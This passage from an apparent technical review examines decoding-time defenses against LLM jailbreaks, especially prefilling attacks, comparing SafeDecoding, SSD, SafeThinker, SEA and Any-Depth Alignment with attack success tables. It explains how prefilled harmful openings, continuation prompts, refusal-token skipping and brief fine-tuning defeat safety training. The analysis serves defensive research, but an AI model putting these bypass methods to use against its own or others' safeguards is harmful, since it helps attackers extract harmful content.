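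A model can also begin by agreeing to help and then refuse. Gu and colleagues designed an attack for someone who knows that the first token will be "I". It adds a string of characters to the request to make "am happy to help" the likely continuation. In one example, Llama-2 says it is happy to help, then writes "However" and declines to explain how to make a bomb. None of the 20 attack prompts succeeded on any of the four models. But 20 is a small sample, and all the prompts were generated on Llama-2, so the true success rate could be well above zero, particularly for attacks made specifically for one of the other models.

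The team also looked for reversals of the kind Xu and colleagues had seen. Two people read 50 answers per model that the keyword judge had marked harmless and found no harmful continuations. This suggests reversals were uncommon on these models, which did not include Guanaco.

GPT-4's ratings are less reassuring. After D-STT, the keyword judge counted 22% of GPTFuzzer attacks on Gemma-2-9B as successful, and GPT-4 gave the answers an average harm score of 2.62. Even if every successful attack scored 5, the answers marked harmless would still have averaged about 1.9, so GPT-4 rated many of them at least somewhat harmful. The keyword judge's phrase list includes "It's important to note", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. The human readers may have used a stricter definition of harm than GPT-4, or their sample may have included few answers to this attack.

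### When is an answer's course settled?

If the first few tokens decided everything, an observer could predict the outcome of an attack from them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested this by tracking logits throughout the answer. They made a list of compliance words and phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and a list of refusal ones, such as "I cannot" and "illegal". At each step t they calculated a margin

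S(t) = (average logit of the top ten compliance tokens) − (average logit of the top ten refusal tokens)

A positive margin favours compliance and a negative one favours refusal. The researchers recorded it for 720 harmful requests across four open models and three kinds of jailbreak, without changing what the models wrote.

The margin tended to turn negative early in failed attacks, and late or never in successful ones. In one example, Mistral-7B received the same harmful question in two disguises. The margin turned negative at the fifth token in the attack that failed and stayed positive until the 42nd token in the one that succeeded.

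Park and colleagues measure how well the margin separates successful from failed attacks using AUC, the probability that it ranks a random successful attack above a random failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.68 for the margin just before the first token, 0.72 for its average over the first three tokens and 0.77 for its average over the first five. Averaging over the whole answer did no better, at 0.76. Most of the margin's predictive value is therefore available early, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether an attack will succeed.

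How well the first five tokens separate outcomes also varies between models and attacks. For GCG attacks, they separated outcomes almost perfectly on Llama-3.1-8B (0.96), although only five attacks succeeded there, and barely at all on Qwen2.5-7B (0.55). The word lists may not suit Qwen well, since its margin also often did not match measurements of its internal activations.

Another of their tests shows how often an early turn towards refusal fails to last. The researchers stopped any answer whose margin had not turned negative within five tokens and replaced it with a refusal, which cut attack success from 39.6% to 13.1%. In the attacks that still succeeded, about a third of the original successes, the margin had turned towards refusal within five tokens but the answer was harmful anyway. On Mistral under GCG, this was true of nearly all the successful attacks, since replacing the other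 answers reduced success only from 56.7% to 53.3%.

Park and colleagues stress that they only observed the logits and did not establish causation. An early negative margin may be a sign that the model has already identified the request as harmful. If so, steering the logits to the same margin might not produce the same outcome. The experiments with forced openings are better evidence about causation.

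A model's tendency to refuse seems to form before it writes anything. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Its AUC for predicting refusal under greedy decoding was above 0.99 on all seven models they tested. This task was easier than predicting which jailbreaks would cause harm, and the classifier could use internal information that a list of words doesn't capture.

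The opening strongly influences the rest of an answer but does not determine it. In the same study, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals on one set of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". At a sampling temperature of 2, 43% of answers to requests the model normally refused left that opening within four tokens, yet about 93% of the sampled answers were still refusals. The model usually refused in other words, so its refusals depended on more than one fixed phrase.

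*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) distinguishes recognising danger from refusing. In a small medical test, its readout of a model's internal "thoughts" contained refusal language for 5 of 14 refused requests while the model was reading the prompt, but for all 14 once it was writing. In six other cases, the model showed the same safety concerns but complied. This fits the observation that steering can bring out a refusal the model would not have given by itself, though 20 cases are too few to show how common the pattern is.

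*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) suggests why the written words matter. The researchers pushed one layer of a multilingual model towards recognising harm. In a single pass, the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared by the output. When they repeated the push at every token, it restored much of the model's refusal behaviour. A push on the logits avoids this fading because it acts at the output, and any token it changes stays in the text.

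### What "only the opening words" gets right and wrong

Steering acts directly only on the opening words, as its critics say. It adds nothing to the logits after that, so the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions over whole answers equals the divergence over their openings. In the earlier worked example, raising refusal openings from 20% to 95% gives a divergence of 1.34 nats whether the answer is three tokens long or 300.

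A refusal opening does change the rest of the answer, so the criticism is wrong if it denies this. Supplying refusal phrases to base models cut harmful answers by more than three-quarters, and D-STT used a single token to greatly reduce the harm ratings GPT-4 gave to Vicuna's answers. These effects are too large to be just a change in wording.

But their size depends on the gap between h_c and h_r, which steering the opening cannot widen. Under the ReNeLLM attack, Vicuna complied almost half the time even after it was forced to begin with a refusal token. Steering harder toward that token could not have helped, because it was already certain to appear. The protection also depends on the model writing its own opening, which a prefilling attack prevents.

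## What happens when someone else writes the opening?

Steering only the opening of an answer gives almost no protection when someone else writes that opening. Two research groups tested SafeDecoding on prefilled answers and found about as many harmful answers with it as without it. Whether this matters in practice depends on who controls the decoder, the software that turns a model's probabilities into text.

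### Where the steering window starts

A prefilling attack fills the positions where a refusal was most likely. The remaining effect of steering depends on how the software counts the steering window.

If the software counts the steering window from the start of the answer, the supplied text uses it up. With a two-token window and ten supplied tokens, the first token the model writes is the eleventh of the answer, and steering has already stopped. The model then continues as it would have without steering. In the earlier worked example, this left the chance of a safe answer at 30%, however strong the steering was.

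If the software counts from the first token the model itself writes, steering still applies, but it has to overcome an opening that already complies. Suppose refusal tokens have a 5% chance of coming first when the model starts its own answer to a harmful request, but only a 0.001% chance of coming next after a harmful opening. By the odds rule, a bias of 2.9 gives an even chance of refusal without the harmful opening, and a bias of 11.5 is needed with it. If an operator used 11.5 for every request, the model would also start with a refusal 91% of the time when asked about soup, assuming the same 0.01% starting probability as before.

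An expert model can avoid this problem only if it favours a refusal at that point in the answer. SafeDecoding's standard expert was trained on refusals that begin at the first token, so its training included no examples of breaking off a harmful answer. If both models continue the harmful sentence, SafeDecoding has almost no difference between them to amplify. Wang and colleagues point out that even if the expert favours a refusal token, that token may fall outside the shared set of candidates.

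Harmless prefilling can weaken steering too. A developer who wants an answer in a data format might supply its opening bracket. If the software counts tokens from the start of the answer, the bracket uses up one of the two tokens in a two-token steering window. A refusal after the bracket would also break the format.

### How much supplied text does it take?

Many safety-tuned models will often complete a harmful answer if given its first few tokens. Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to 330 instructions, gave models the first few tokens of each answer, and let them write the rest. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

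They attribute this to shallow safety alignment, in which safety training is concentrated in the early positions of a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the same pattern.

Some jailbreaks exploit the same weakness indirectly. Attacks such as GCG typically search for a prompt that makes a compliant opening very likely. The model still generates that opening, so steering has a chance to override the attack there, whereas a prefilled opening is already in place when decoding begins.

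### Direct tests of SafeDecoding

Wang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on the same 330 instructions, supplying the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of each harmful answer. A Qwen model judged the results. Fang and colleagues used the same instructions and lengths but had a DeepSeek model as judge. Each cell gives the attack success rate without steering, followed by the rate with SafeDecoding:

| Model | Test | 10 tokens supplied | 20 tokens supplied | 40 tokens supplied |
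|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wang and colleagues | 33.0% → 33.9% | 34.2% → 34.5% | 34.5% → 33.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | Wang and colleagues | 25.2% → 25.2% | 32.4% → 30.6% | 27.9% → 30.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Wang and colleagues | 68.2% → 64.5% | 68.8% → 68.8% | 65.8% → 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fang and colleagues | 32.1% → 33.0% | 32.1% → 32.1% | 33.0% → 32.7% |

The largest improvement was 12 fewer harmful answers out of 330, on Vicuna with ten supplied tokens. Fang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, where attacks that supplied 20 tokens succeeded more than 80% of the time with SafeDecoding and 78.8% without it.

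Both groups were proposing rival methods, but a badly trained expert is an unlikely explanation for SafeDecoding's failure on Vicuna when someone else wrote the opening. In the same study by Wang and colleagues, SafeDecoding worked well on Vicuna when the model wrote its own opening, reducing the success rate of GCG from 86% to 0%, PAIR from 80% to 4%, and DeepInception from 58% to 0%.

Neither group states where SafeDecoding's two-token window began. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their own method. If they also used it for SafeDecoding, and the window had already passed, every answer would have stayed the same. But the average harm score changed slightly in all nine of their comparisons, rising on the two Llama models and falling on Vicuna. This suggests that steering changed some answers without making them much safer, although an inconsistent judge could also produce small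 changes.

The harm scores also show that a failed attack was not always a clean refusal. With 20 supplied tokens, unsteered Llama-2-7B averaged a harm score of 3.40 out of 5, with an attack success rate of 34%. Even if every successful attack scored 5, the failed attacks averaged about 2.6. The judge may have counted the supplied text as part of the answer, or the model may have given some harmful detail before stopping.

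### Can two tokens still turn an answer around?

Steering two tokens can be enough if the expert has learned to recover from a harmful opening. Fang and colleagues trained such an expert using 256 harmful instructions. Half the time, the refusal came at the start of the answer, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

They then used this expert to steer Llama-3-8B for only the first two decoding steps. These must have come after the supplied text, because steering had a large effect:

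| Steering | 10 tokens supplied | 20 tokens supplied | 40 tokens supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Two tokens, expert trained to recover | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% |

So a short window does not by itself explain SafeDecoding's failure. Once two tokens shift the answer towards a refusal, the unsteered model usually continues in that direction, just as it does when a refusal comes first. The standard expert cannot start that shift. However, the expert's training may not account for the whole improvement, because the method also uses the expert's token outright when the two models' predictions differ strongly.

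The original model may still be able to recognise the harm at this stage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the tokens that mark the start of a model's turn and found a strong internal safety signal. The signal was much weaker at the last token the model had written.

### Showing the model examples of refusals

An operator can also try placing example conversations before the user's request. This method, called in-context learning, changes neither the weights nor the decoding rule. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of example on nine open models, using attacks that supplied the first six tokens of the model's response. In one kind of example, the model refuses a harmful question immediately. In the other, it starts to comply and then changes course with a word such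 as "however".

On AdvBench, a trained judge model gave these attack success rates for five of the models:

| Model | No examples | Immediate refusals | Refusals after a compliant start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 1.0% |

Examples of immediate refusal helped Falcon considerably but made little difference to the other four models. These examples show what to do at the first token, which the attacker has already written. Increasing their number from 2 to 16 did not help much either. Examples that switch to refusal partway through match the model's situation much better, and adding more of them helped.

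Steering with a list of tokens drawn from ordinary refusals may promote the wrong words after a compliant opening, because a refusal at that point is more likely to begin with "However" than with "Sorry". Adding "However" to the list would cause other problems, since the word is also common in harmless answers.

Xue and colleagues found that the better examples also made most of the models refuse many more harmless questions, and that larger models were no less prone to this. The protection was uneven. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the examples reduced attack success on Vicuna-7B only from 68.2% to 62.9%. On a third test set, attacks that combined prefilling with other jailbreaks succeeded against the same model 72% to 78% of the time despite the examples, compared with 10% for prefilling alone.

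Safety training can offer some protection after a harmful opening, even if not enough. Xue and colleagues conclude that current safety training does not help against prefilling, because they found Vicuna-13B about as vulnerable as a version of it without safety training. But Vicuna's safety training is weak, and the Llama models resisted far more attacks in the same study.

### Continuation attacks

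A continuation attack is harder to classify because the unfinished harmful text can appear in different places. If it appears in the model's answer, the attack is a form of prefilling, so a window counted from the start of the answer has already passed, while one counted from the first token the model generates is still active.

If the text is in the user's message, the model has not yet started its answer, so both ways of counting give the same window and steering can act on the first token. A refusal may still be unlikely, because the request invites the model to continue the text. Steering should have a better chance than under prefilling, since the model can begin with "I cannot" without breaking off its own sentence. An expert trained on plainly worded requests might also recognise the unfinished text as harmful and favour a refusal.

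This is a prediction, however, and there is much less evidence on continuation attacks than on prefilling. Neither Wang's nor Fang's group reports a separate test of SafeDecoding on continuation attacks, and no other published test appears to measure how well first-token steering works against them.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) suggests why a model might fail to refuse when a jailbreak prompts it to continue harmful content. The study disabled individual attention heads and measured how attack success changed. It identified some heads that support safety and others that support continuation, and concluded that the jailbreak arises from a conflict between the two. Logit steering acts after this conflict has shaped the token scores, so it can restore a refusal only if the adjustment is large enough to overcome the model's preference for continuing.

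### Who controls the decoder?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can make steering compulsory and reject any request that includes the start of an answer. Rejecting these requests stops prefilling completely, so neither the model nor the steering method has to withstand it.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to skip introductions, enforce data formats and keep Claude in character during role-play. Qi and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers could exploit prefilling.

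Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from newer models. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support it, and the later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 return an error if a customer tries it. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the notes that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5 for the same reason, which implies that the older model accepted prefilled answers. Anthropic gives no reason for the change in the entry for Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether safety was the motive.

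Developers lost prefilling, a convenient tool, but they can still do some of what they used it for. A week before launching Opus 4.6, Anthropic had moved a feature called structured outputs out of beta for several earlier models. It guarantees that an answer follows a chosen data format, which was one of the main reasons developers used prefilling.

Other companies may have different rules. In *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that a file-creation task failed with Claude because of prefilling but worked with Gemini. This is weak evidence that Gemini accepted the prefilled answer, because the software may have sent Gemini a different kind of request. A forum post also does not establish Google's policy.

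Sampling settings also affect safety. Qi and colleagues note that an attacker who can vary these settings and draw many answers has a good chance of getting a harmful one, because some answers will not begin with a refusal. Providers can restrict these settings, as they can prefilling. Anthropic rejects non-default values for temperature and two related settings on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, although the entries announcing this do not describe it as a safety measure.

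With open weights, the person running the model controls all of these choices and can leave out the steering code, so even a method that resisted prefilling perfectly would offer no protection against them. A company that hosts an open model can still enforce steering on its own service.

The SafeDecoding tests therefore apply most directly to a service that enforces steering but still accepts prefilled answers. Such a service could reject them, as Anthropic now does on newer models, or check the supplied text before the model continues it. If it did neither, it would be about as vulnerable to prefilling with SafeDecoding as without it.

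### Protection built into the weights

For open models, any protection against prefilling has to come mainly from the weights, and current training does not provide enough. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the largest study of these attacks so far, found that prefilling was consistently effective against all major current open-weight models.

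One remedy is to train models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This makes a refusal likely after a harmful opening, but it protects only if the decoder selects the likely tokens. Vega and Singh (2026) found in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* that attackers can still extract harmful content from models trained this way by skipping the likely refusal tokens.

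PRESTO, a proposed remedy, adds a training term that regularizes the attention the model pays to harmful supplied text. Paying less attention to the harmful opening should make the model less likely to continue it. This training also changes how the model ranks tokens other than refusals. A fixed bonus on refusal tokens cannot change that ranking, because it leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged relative to one another.

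Vega and Singh tested PRESTO on three popular open models against attackers who skipped refusals. It lowered the average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much an answer helps with a harmful request, by a factor of up to 4.7.

Because PRESTO changes the weights, its protection stays with the model when someone downloads it. But that person can also retrain the model. Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's ordinary safety training with only six fine-tuning steps.

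## Can steering beyond the opening give deeper protection?

Steering can make an answer safe after a harmful start, but usually only if the guiding model has learned to recover from such starts. The two methods with the most direct evidence train a second model to recover, then use steering to pass that ability to the model writing the answer. Other methods optimise the whole answer at once, or check the answer during generation and stop it if it becomes harmful.

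### Training a model to recover

The recovery training that Fang and colleagues gave their expert comes from Qi and colleagues, who tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In about half of the examples, the model learns to break off a harmful answer within its first 100 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and refuse. The training minimises

0.2 · E[−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 · E[−log P(original answer | ordinary request)]

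The second term has the model reproduce answers it gave to ordinary requests before the training, so that it learns to recover without changing how it handles everything else.

The training reduced attack success from 42.1% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were supplied. It helped less against GCG, whose success on HEx-PHI requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General quality hardly changed, with the model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%.

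These supplied openings were all shorter than the 100 tokens the training covered, so the test doesn't show what happens further into an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that models should learn to recover from harmful text at any position, since such text can also appear after a long refusal.

### Passing the ability to a larger model

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) needs less computing for training because it trains only a small model. Wang and colleagues gave TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the same recovery training and used it as the expert for models with 7 to 13 billion. The two models need the same vocabulary but can have different designs.

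SSD builds on speculative sampling and works as follows:

1. The small expert drafts three tokens.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities at all three positions in one run, which takes less time than three separate runs.
3. At each position, SSD combines the two models' probabilities and chooses a token from the result. If the choice differs from the draft, SSD keeps its own choice, throws away the remaining drafts and asks the expert for new ones.
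4. After every seven tokens, SSD works out the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the expert drafted and the combined distribution accepted. A high ratio suggests an ordinary request, and a low one suggests an attack.

SSD uses SafeDecoding's combining formula, p(v) + α · (p_expert(v) − p(v)), but applies it throughout the answer and changes the settings according to the match ratio.

When the ratio is high, SSD chooses from the intersection of the two models' lists of likely tokens and gives the expert little weight (α = 0.3 for the Llama-2 models). If the intersection contains none of the large model's top few candidates, SSD uses the large model's ten most likely tokens instead, so that a weak expert cannot exclude a good answer. When the ratio is low, SSD chooses from the union of the two top-ten lists and raises α to 0.8. A refusal token is then still available even if the large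 model ranks it very low, which SafeDecoding's intersection could not guarantee.

### Why one fixed strength fails

Wang and colleagues first tried a simpler design, with TinyLlama steering Llama-2-13B at a single strength. They measured safety with 20-token prefilling attacks and ability with GSM8K, which contains primary-school arithmetic problems. A low strength gave too little protection, and raising it severely reduced accuracy on GSM8K.

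An invented example shows why. In the first two rows, someone has supplied a harmful opening. The large model would continue it with "and", while the expert would break off with "I cannot". In the last two rows, the models are working out a sum whose next digit is 7.

| Next token | Large model | Small expert | Combined, α = 0.3 | Combined, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" (continues the harm) | 90% | 5% | 64.5% | 22% |
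| "I" (begins a refusal) | 0.1% | 85% | 25.6% | 68% |
| "7" (correct) | 90% | 20% | 69% | 34% |
| "4" (wrong) | 5% | 60% | 21.5% | 49% |

With greedy decoding at α = 0.3, the steered model gets the sum right but continues the harmful text. At α = 0.8, it refuses to continue the text but gets the sum wrong. The expert's predictions are better than the large model's on the harmful text and worse on the sum, so the steering strength has to depend on the request. SafeDecoding avoids much of this problem because its expert is a copy of the original model and steers only two tokens.

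The match ratio provides the missing information only if the two models disagree more on attacks than on sums. On average they did, especially at the start of the answer. The signal is still indirect, because the models also disagree when a problem is too hard for the smaller one.

SSD begins every answer in the intersection setting. The match-ratio threshold starts at 0.6, so SSD switches to the union setting if four or fewer of the first seven tokens match. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses this rule, contradicting the text, presumably by mistake.) The threshold then drops by 0.1 after every seven tokens in which the setting stays the same. In an answer that begins normally, the threshold reaches zero after 42 tokens. From then on SSD keeps steering but will hardly ever switch settings, so it detects risk mainly near the beginning of what the model writes.

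### What SSD achieves

Wang and colleagues compared SSD with giving the large model the recovery training directly. The table shows the success of attacks that supplied 10, 20 and 40 tokens, followed by the arithmetic score:

| Model | Method | Attack success (10 / 20 / 40 tokens) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 33.0% / 34.2% / 34.5% | 15.9 |
| | Recovery training | 1.2% / 4.5% / 10.0% | 11.6 |
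| | SSD | 3.6% / 5.8% / 9.7% | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 25.2% / 32.4% / 27.9% | 32.3 |
| | SSD | 3.3% / 5.5% / 8.2% | 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.2% / 68.8% / 65.8% | 24.6 |
| | Recovery training | 20.6% / 26.7% / 25.5% | 11.0 |
| | SSD | 10.9% / 10.3% / 14.6% | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 46.7% / 49.8% / 50.2% | 81.8 |
| | Recovery training | 0.9% / 1.5% / 2.4% | 10.3 |
| | SSD | 2.5% / 5.9% / 4.7% | 75.2 |

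On every model, SSD prevented most of the attacks that had succeeded, while ordinary SafeDecoding prevented almost none. On Llama-2-7B, SSD's answers had a higher average harm score than the retrained model's, even when equally few attacks succeeded (1.85 versus 1.54 at 40 tokens). One likely reason is that SSD generates seven tokens before it first checks the match ratio, so some harmful text can appear before the refusal.

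Part of SSD's large apparent advantage over retraining in arithmetic may come from how the team retrained the models. They used the default data from Qi and colleagues, in which the anchor consists of Llama-2's answers. Vicuna therefore learned to answer ordinary questions as Llama-2 does, and began opening replies with phrases such as "Of course! I'm happy to help". Training on another, weaker model's answers could easily damage arithmetic too. An anchor of each model's own answers might have given much better results.

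Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.8% of harmless XSTest questions with SSD, 20.0% without it, and 29.6% after retraining. SSD also cut the time per token to 0.71 times the usual on Llama-2-13B and about 0.9 times on the 7B models, because the large model could often accept several drafted tokens at once.

The small expert was less useful against ordinary jailbreaks. On Vicuna, PAIR still succeeded 18% of the time with SSD, GCG 10% and DeepInception 8%, whereas SafeDecoding had held all three to 4% or less. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. On Llama-2-7B, giving the expert more weight in the intersection setting, by raising α from 0.4 to 0.6, cut the success of GCG and PAIR from 4% to 2% but raised that of 20-token prefilling attacks from 5.5% to 8.2%. With more weight on the expert, the combined distribution agrees with the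 expert's drafts more often, which can hide the disagreement that SSD relies on.

Letting a small model influence the output can also make a large one less safe. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied "lossy" methods, which gain speed by accepting drafts that the large model would not have written itself. These methods raised the success rate of jailbreaks much faster than they lowered the quality of ordinary answers. The paper's remedy is to check drafts more strictly at early positions. In SSD, by contrast, the small model is the safer of the two, so its influence makes the output safer, but SSD depends just as much on what that model has learned.

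### When the expert does better alone

SafeThinker, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, uses an expert of the same size as the original model. This "twin" is a copy of the model with the same recovery training, anchored to the copy's own earlier answers. A small classifier called the gateway reads the original model's hidden activations and sends each request along one of three routes:

- If the request looks clearly harmful, the user gets a fixed refusal.
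- If it looks clearly harmless, the twin answers. This catches attacks that the gateway misses, including many prefilled ones.
- If the gateway is unsure, the original model answers with adaptive steering.

The gateway's classification counts as uncertain when its probabilities for "harmful" and "safe" differ by 0.7 or less, so anything to which the gateway assigns a 15% to 85% probability of being harmful goes to steering.

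Adaptive steering compares the two models' probabilities over a small shared set of tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the similarity is below 0.2, the method takes the twin's most likely token. Otherwise it mixes the probabilities, with 80% of the weight on the twin. It steers only the first two tokens the model writes, so SafeThinker steers beyond the opening of a response only when someone else has supplied the opening.

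Fang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3-8B. The last two columns show attacks in which the model wrote its own opening:

| Set-up | 10 tokens supplied | 20 tokens supplied | 40 tokens supplied | Jailbroken | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Adaptive steering alone | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Twin answering alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
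| Full SafeThinker | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

Prefilling attacks succeeded about ten times as often against the steered model as against the twin alone: 19 to 26 of 330 attacks at each prefill length, compared with about two. With steering, the original model takes over after two tokens and can drift back to the harmful text. The twin alone keeps writing, and it has learned to finish the refusal. Most of the benefit of steering seems to come from the twin's training. In a separate test with ten prefilled tokens, turning off the rule that lets the twin overrule the original model raised attack success only from 2.1% to 3.9%.

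Steering did protect better than the twin alone against other jailbreaks. It let through about one of the 500 Jailbroken prompts, compared with 19 for the twin, and none of the DeepInception prompts, compared with about ten. One possible reason is that the twin samples its tokens when it answers alone, so it sometimes misses a refusal token even when that token is the most likely. Steering always takes the twin's most likely token when the two models' predictions differ strongly. Another possible reason is that the original model may be better at completing a refusal once it has begun. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

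SafeThinker's results give little support to the usual argument for steering, that an expert is too cautious or too weak to answer everyone by itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gateway sent every GSM8K problem and 152 of 160 MT-Bench prompts to the twin, so the system's scores on these tests are almost entirely the twin's. The system scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 88.7% for the original model, and 6.92 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.01. The GSM8K result also suggests that recovery training need not harm arithmetic if the anchor is right. The twin might still be more likely than the original to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, but Fang and colleagues did not report a test of this.

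An operator who can train a full-size expert this good has little reason to steer another model with it, at least against prefilling. Running the expert alone would use less memory. Steering makes more sense when, as in SSD, the expert is too small to answer well and the operator cannot afford to train the large model. Model size may also be a problem for SafeThinker, since prefilling attacks on Qwen2.5-14B still succeeded 11.5% to 13.6% of the time.

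### Removing tokens that are likely to end badly

SSD and SafeThinker both infer danger from disagreement between models. Einbinder and colleagues estimate it directly, with a classifier that predicts the probability V(x, v) that the finished answer will be safe if v comes next. Their method, value-filtered decoding, removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the remaining tokens in their original proportions:

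P′(v | x) ∝ P(v | x) if V(x, v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

This rule can work in the middle of an answer, where a fixed bonus works less well. Suppose that after a harmful opening, every likely next token has at most a 10% chance of leading to a safe ending, while "However" has an 80% chance of doing so but only a 0.001% probability of coming next. With c = 0.3, the filter removes every token except "However", so the model writes it. For a harmless question, such as one about soup, every token passes and the filter doesn't change the output.

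The threshold also limits needless interference. If p is the probability that the model would answer a request safely without steering, the share of its safe answers that the filter alters is at most

c / (1 − c) · (1 − p) / p

averaged over requests. At c = 0.3, the limit is about 0.4% for a request the model handles safely 99% of the time. It is 59% for a request like the earlier worked example, where p was 0.42, so the guarantee is useful mainly for ordinary requests.

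The bound holds for the true value of V, but a real classifier makes errors, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold on answers already known to be safe. The rule also requires at least one token to pass at every step. After a long harmful opening there may be no such token, and the operator would then need a fallback, such as stopping generation.

### Optimising the whole answer at once

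Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, avoid writing from left to right. Their method, SEA (short for Simple Energy Adaptation), starts with a complete draft from the model and revises the logits at every position together. It aims for the distribution

P*(answer) ∝ P(answer) · exp(α · reward)

which balances the reward of the whole answer against its distance from the model. Because SEA has a complete draft, it can score the reward instead of forecasting it.

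Words come in discrete units, which makes it hard to improve a sentence by small steps. SEA therefore works on the table of logits behind the draft, with one row per position. It calculates how a small change to each logit would affect the model's log probability and the reward, moves all the logits a little in the direction that increases their sum, and adds random noise. If z is the table of logits, each step is

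z ← z + η · ∇[log P(z) + α · reward(z)] + noise

where η is the step size. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, would eventually draw samples from the target distribution. SEA stops after 10 to 50 steps, so it only approximates it, and then turns the final logits into text.

SEA can produce much safer answers than choosing among finished ones. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions, but not specifically to be safe, gave harmful answers to 66% of 520 harmful requests. Picking the best of 64 answers lowered this to 44%, and SEA lowered it to 5.6%. The reward model accounts for only part of the improvement, since the rate fell to 19.6% even without it. Yuan and colleagues think the random noise helps SEA explore answers that the model would rarely write.

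The experiments also included prefilling attacks on 50 of the requests, with three lengths of supplied text. Picking the best of several answers failed more often as the supplied text grew, because every candidate continued the same harmful opening. With SEA, no attack succeeded on the safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at any length. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used only 50 requests, at most seven supplied tokens and a very small model.

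SEA's changes are spread over the whole answer. In one example, the KL divergence between the original and revised distributions was around 5 for most tokens and close to 8 near the end. Even for a model that answered safely only 1% of the time, a total divergence of 4.6 nats over the entire answer would be enough to make it always answer safely. SEA seems to change the distribution by about that much at every token, so it may also alter parts of the answer unrelated to safety.

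With an 8-billion-parameter model running on two large graphics processors, SEA took 5 to 9 seconds per answer, about as long as writing 64 answers and choosing one. The user has to wait until the revision is finished.

### Interrupting the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* has the model reassess what it has written, without changing the logits. It inserts the assistant header, the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, in the middle of the answer. Safety training has taught models to refuse just after this header, so inserting it again recreates the position where they are most likely to refuse.

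In the "rethinking" version, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user gets the refusal and the answer ends. If not, the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The probe version checks for harm without waiting for the model to write anything. It inserts the header into a temporary copy, reads the hidden state at one of the header's tokens and passes that state to a linear classifier, which stops the answer if the state looks harmful. The researchers trained the classifier on about 600,000 hidden states from harmful and harmless conversations.

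They tested both versions with far longer supplied text than the steering studies used. For Gemma-2-9B with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the results were:

| Method | Refused or stopped, AdvBench | Refused or stopped, HEx-PHI | Harmless XSTest questions refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
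| Asking the model if its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Separate classifier (Granite Guardian) | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

Recovery training still helps at five times the depth it was trained on, but it fails almost half the time. The detectors do much better, and a long harmful answer is probably easier for them to catch because it gives them more evidence. More harmful text makes recovery harder for the model generating the answer, because a refusal becomes a less natural continuation.

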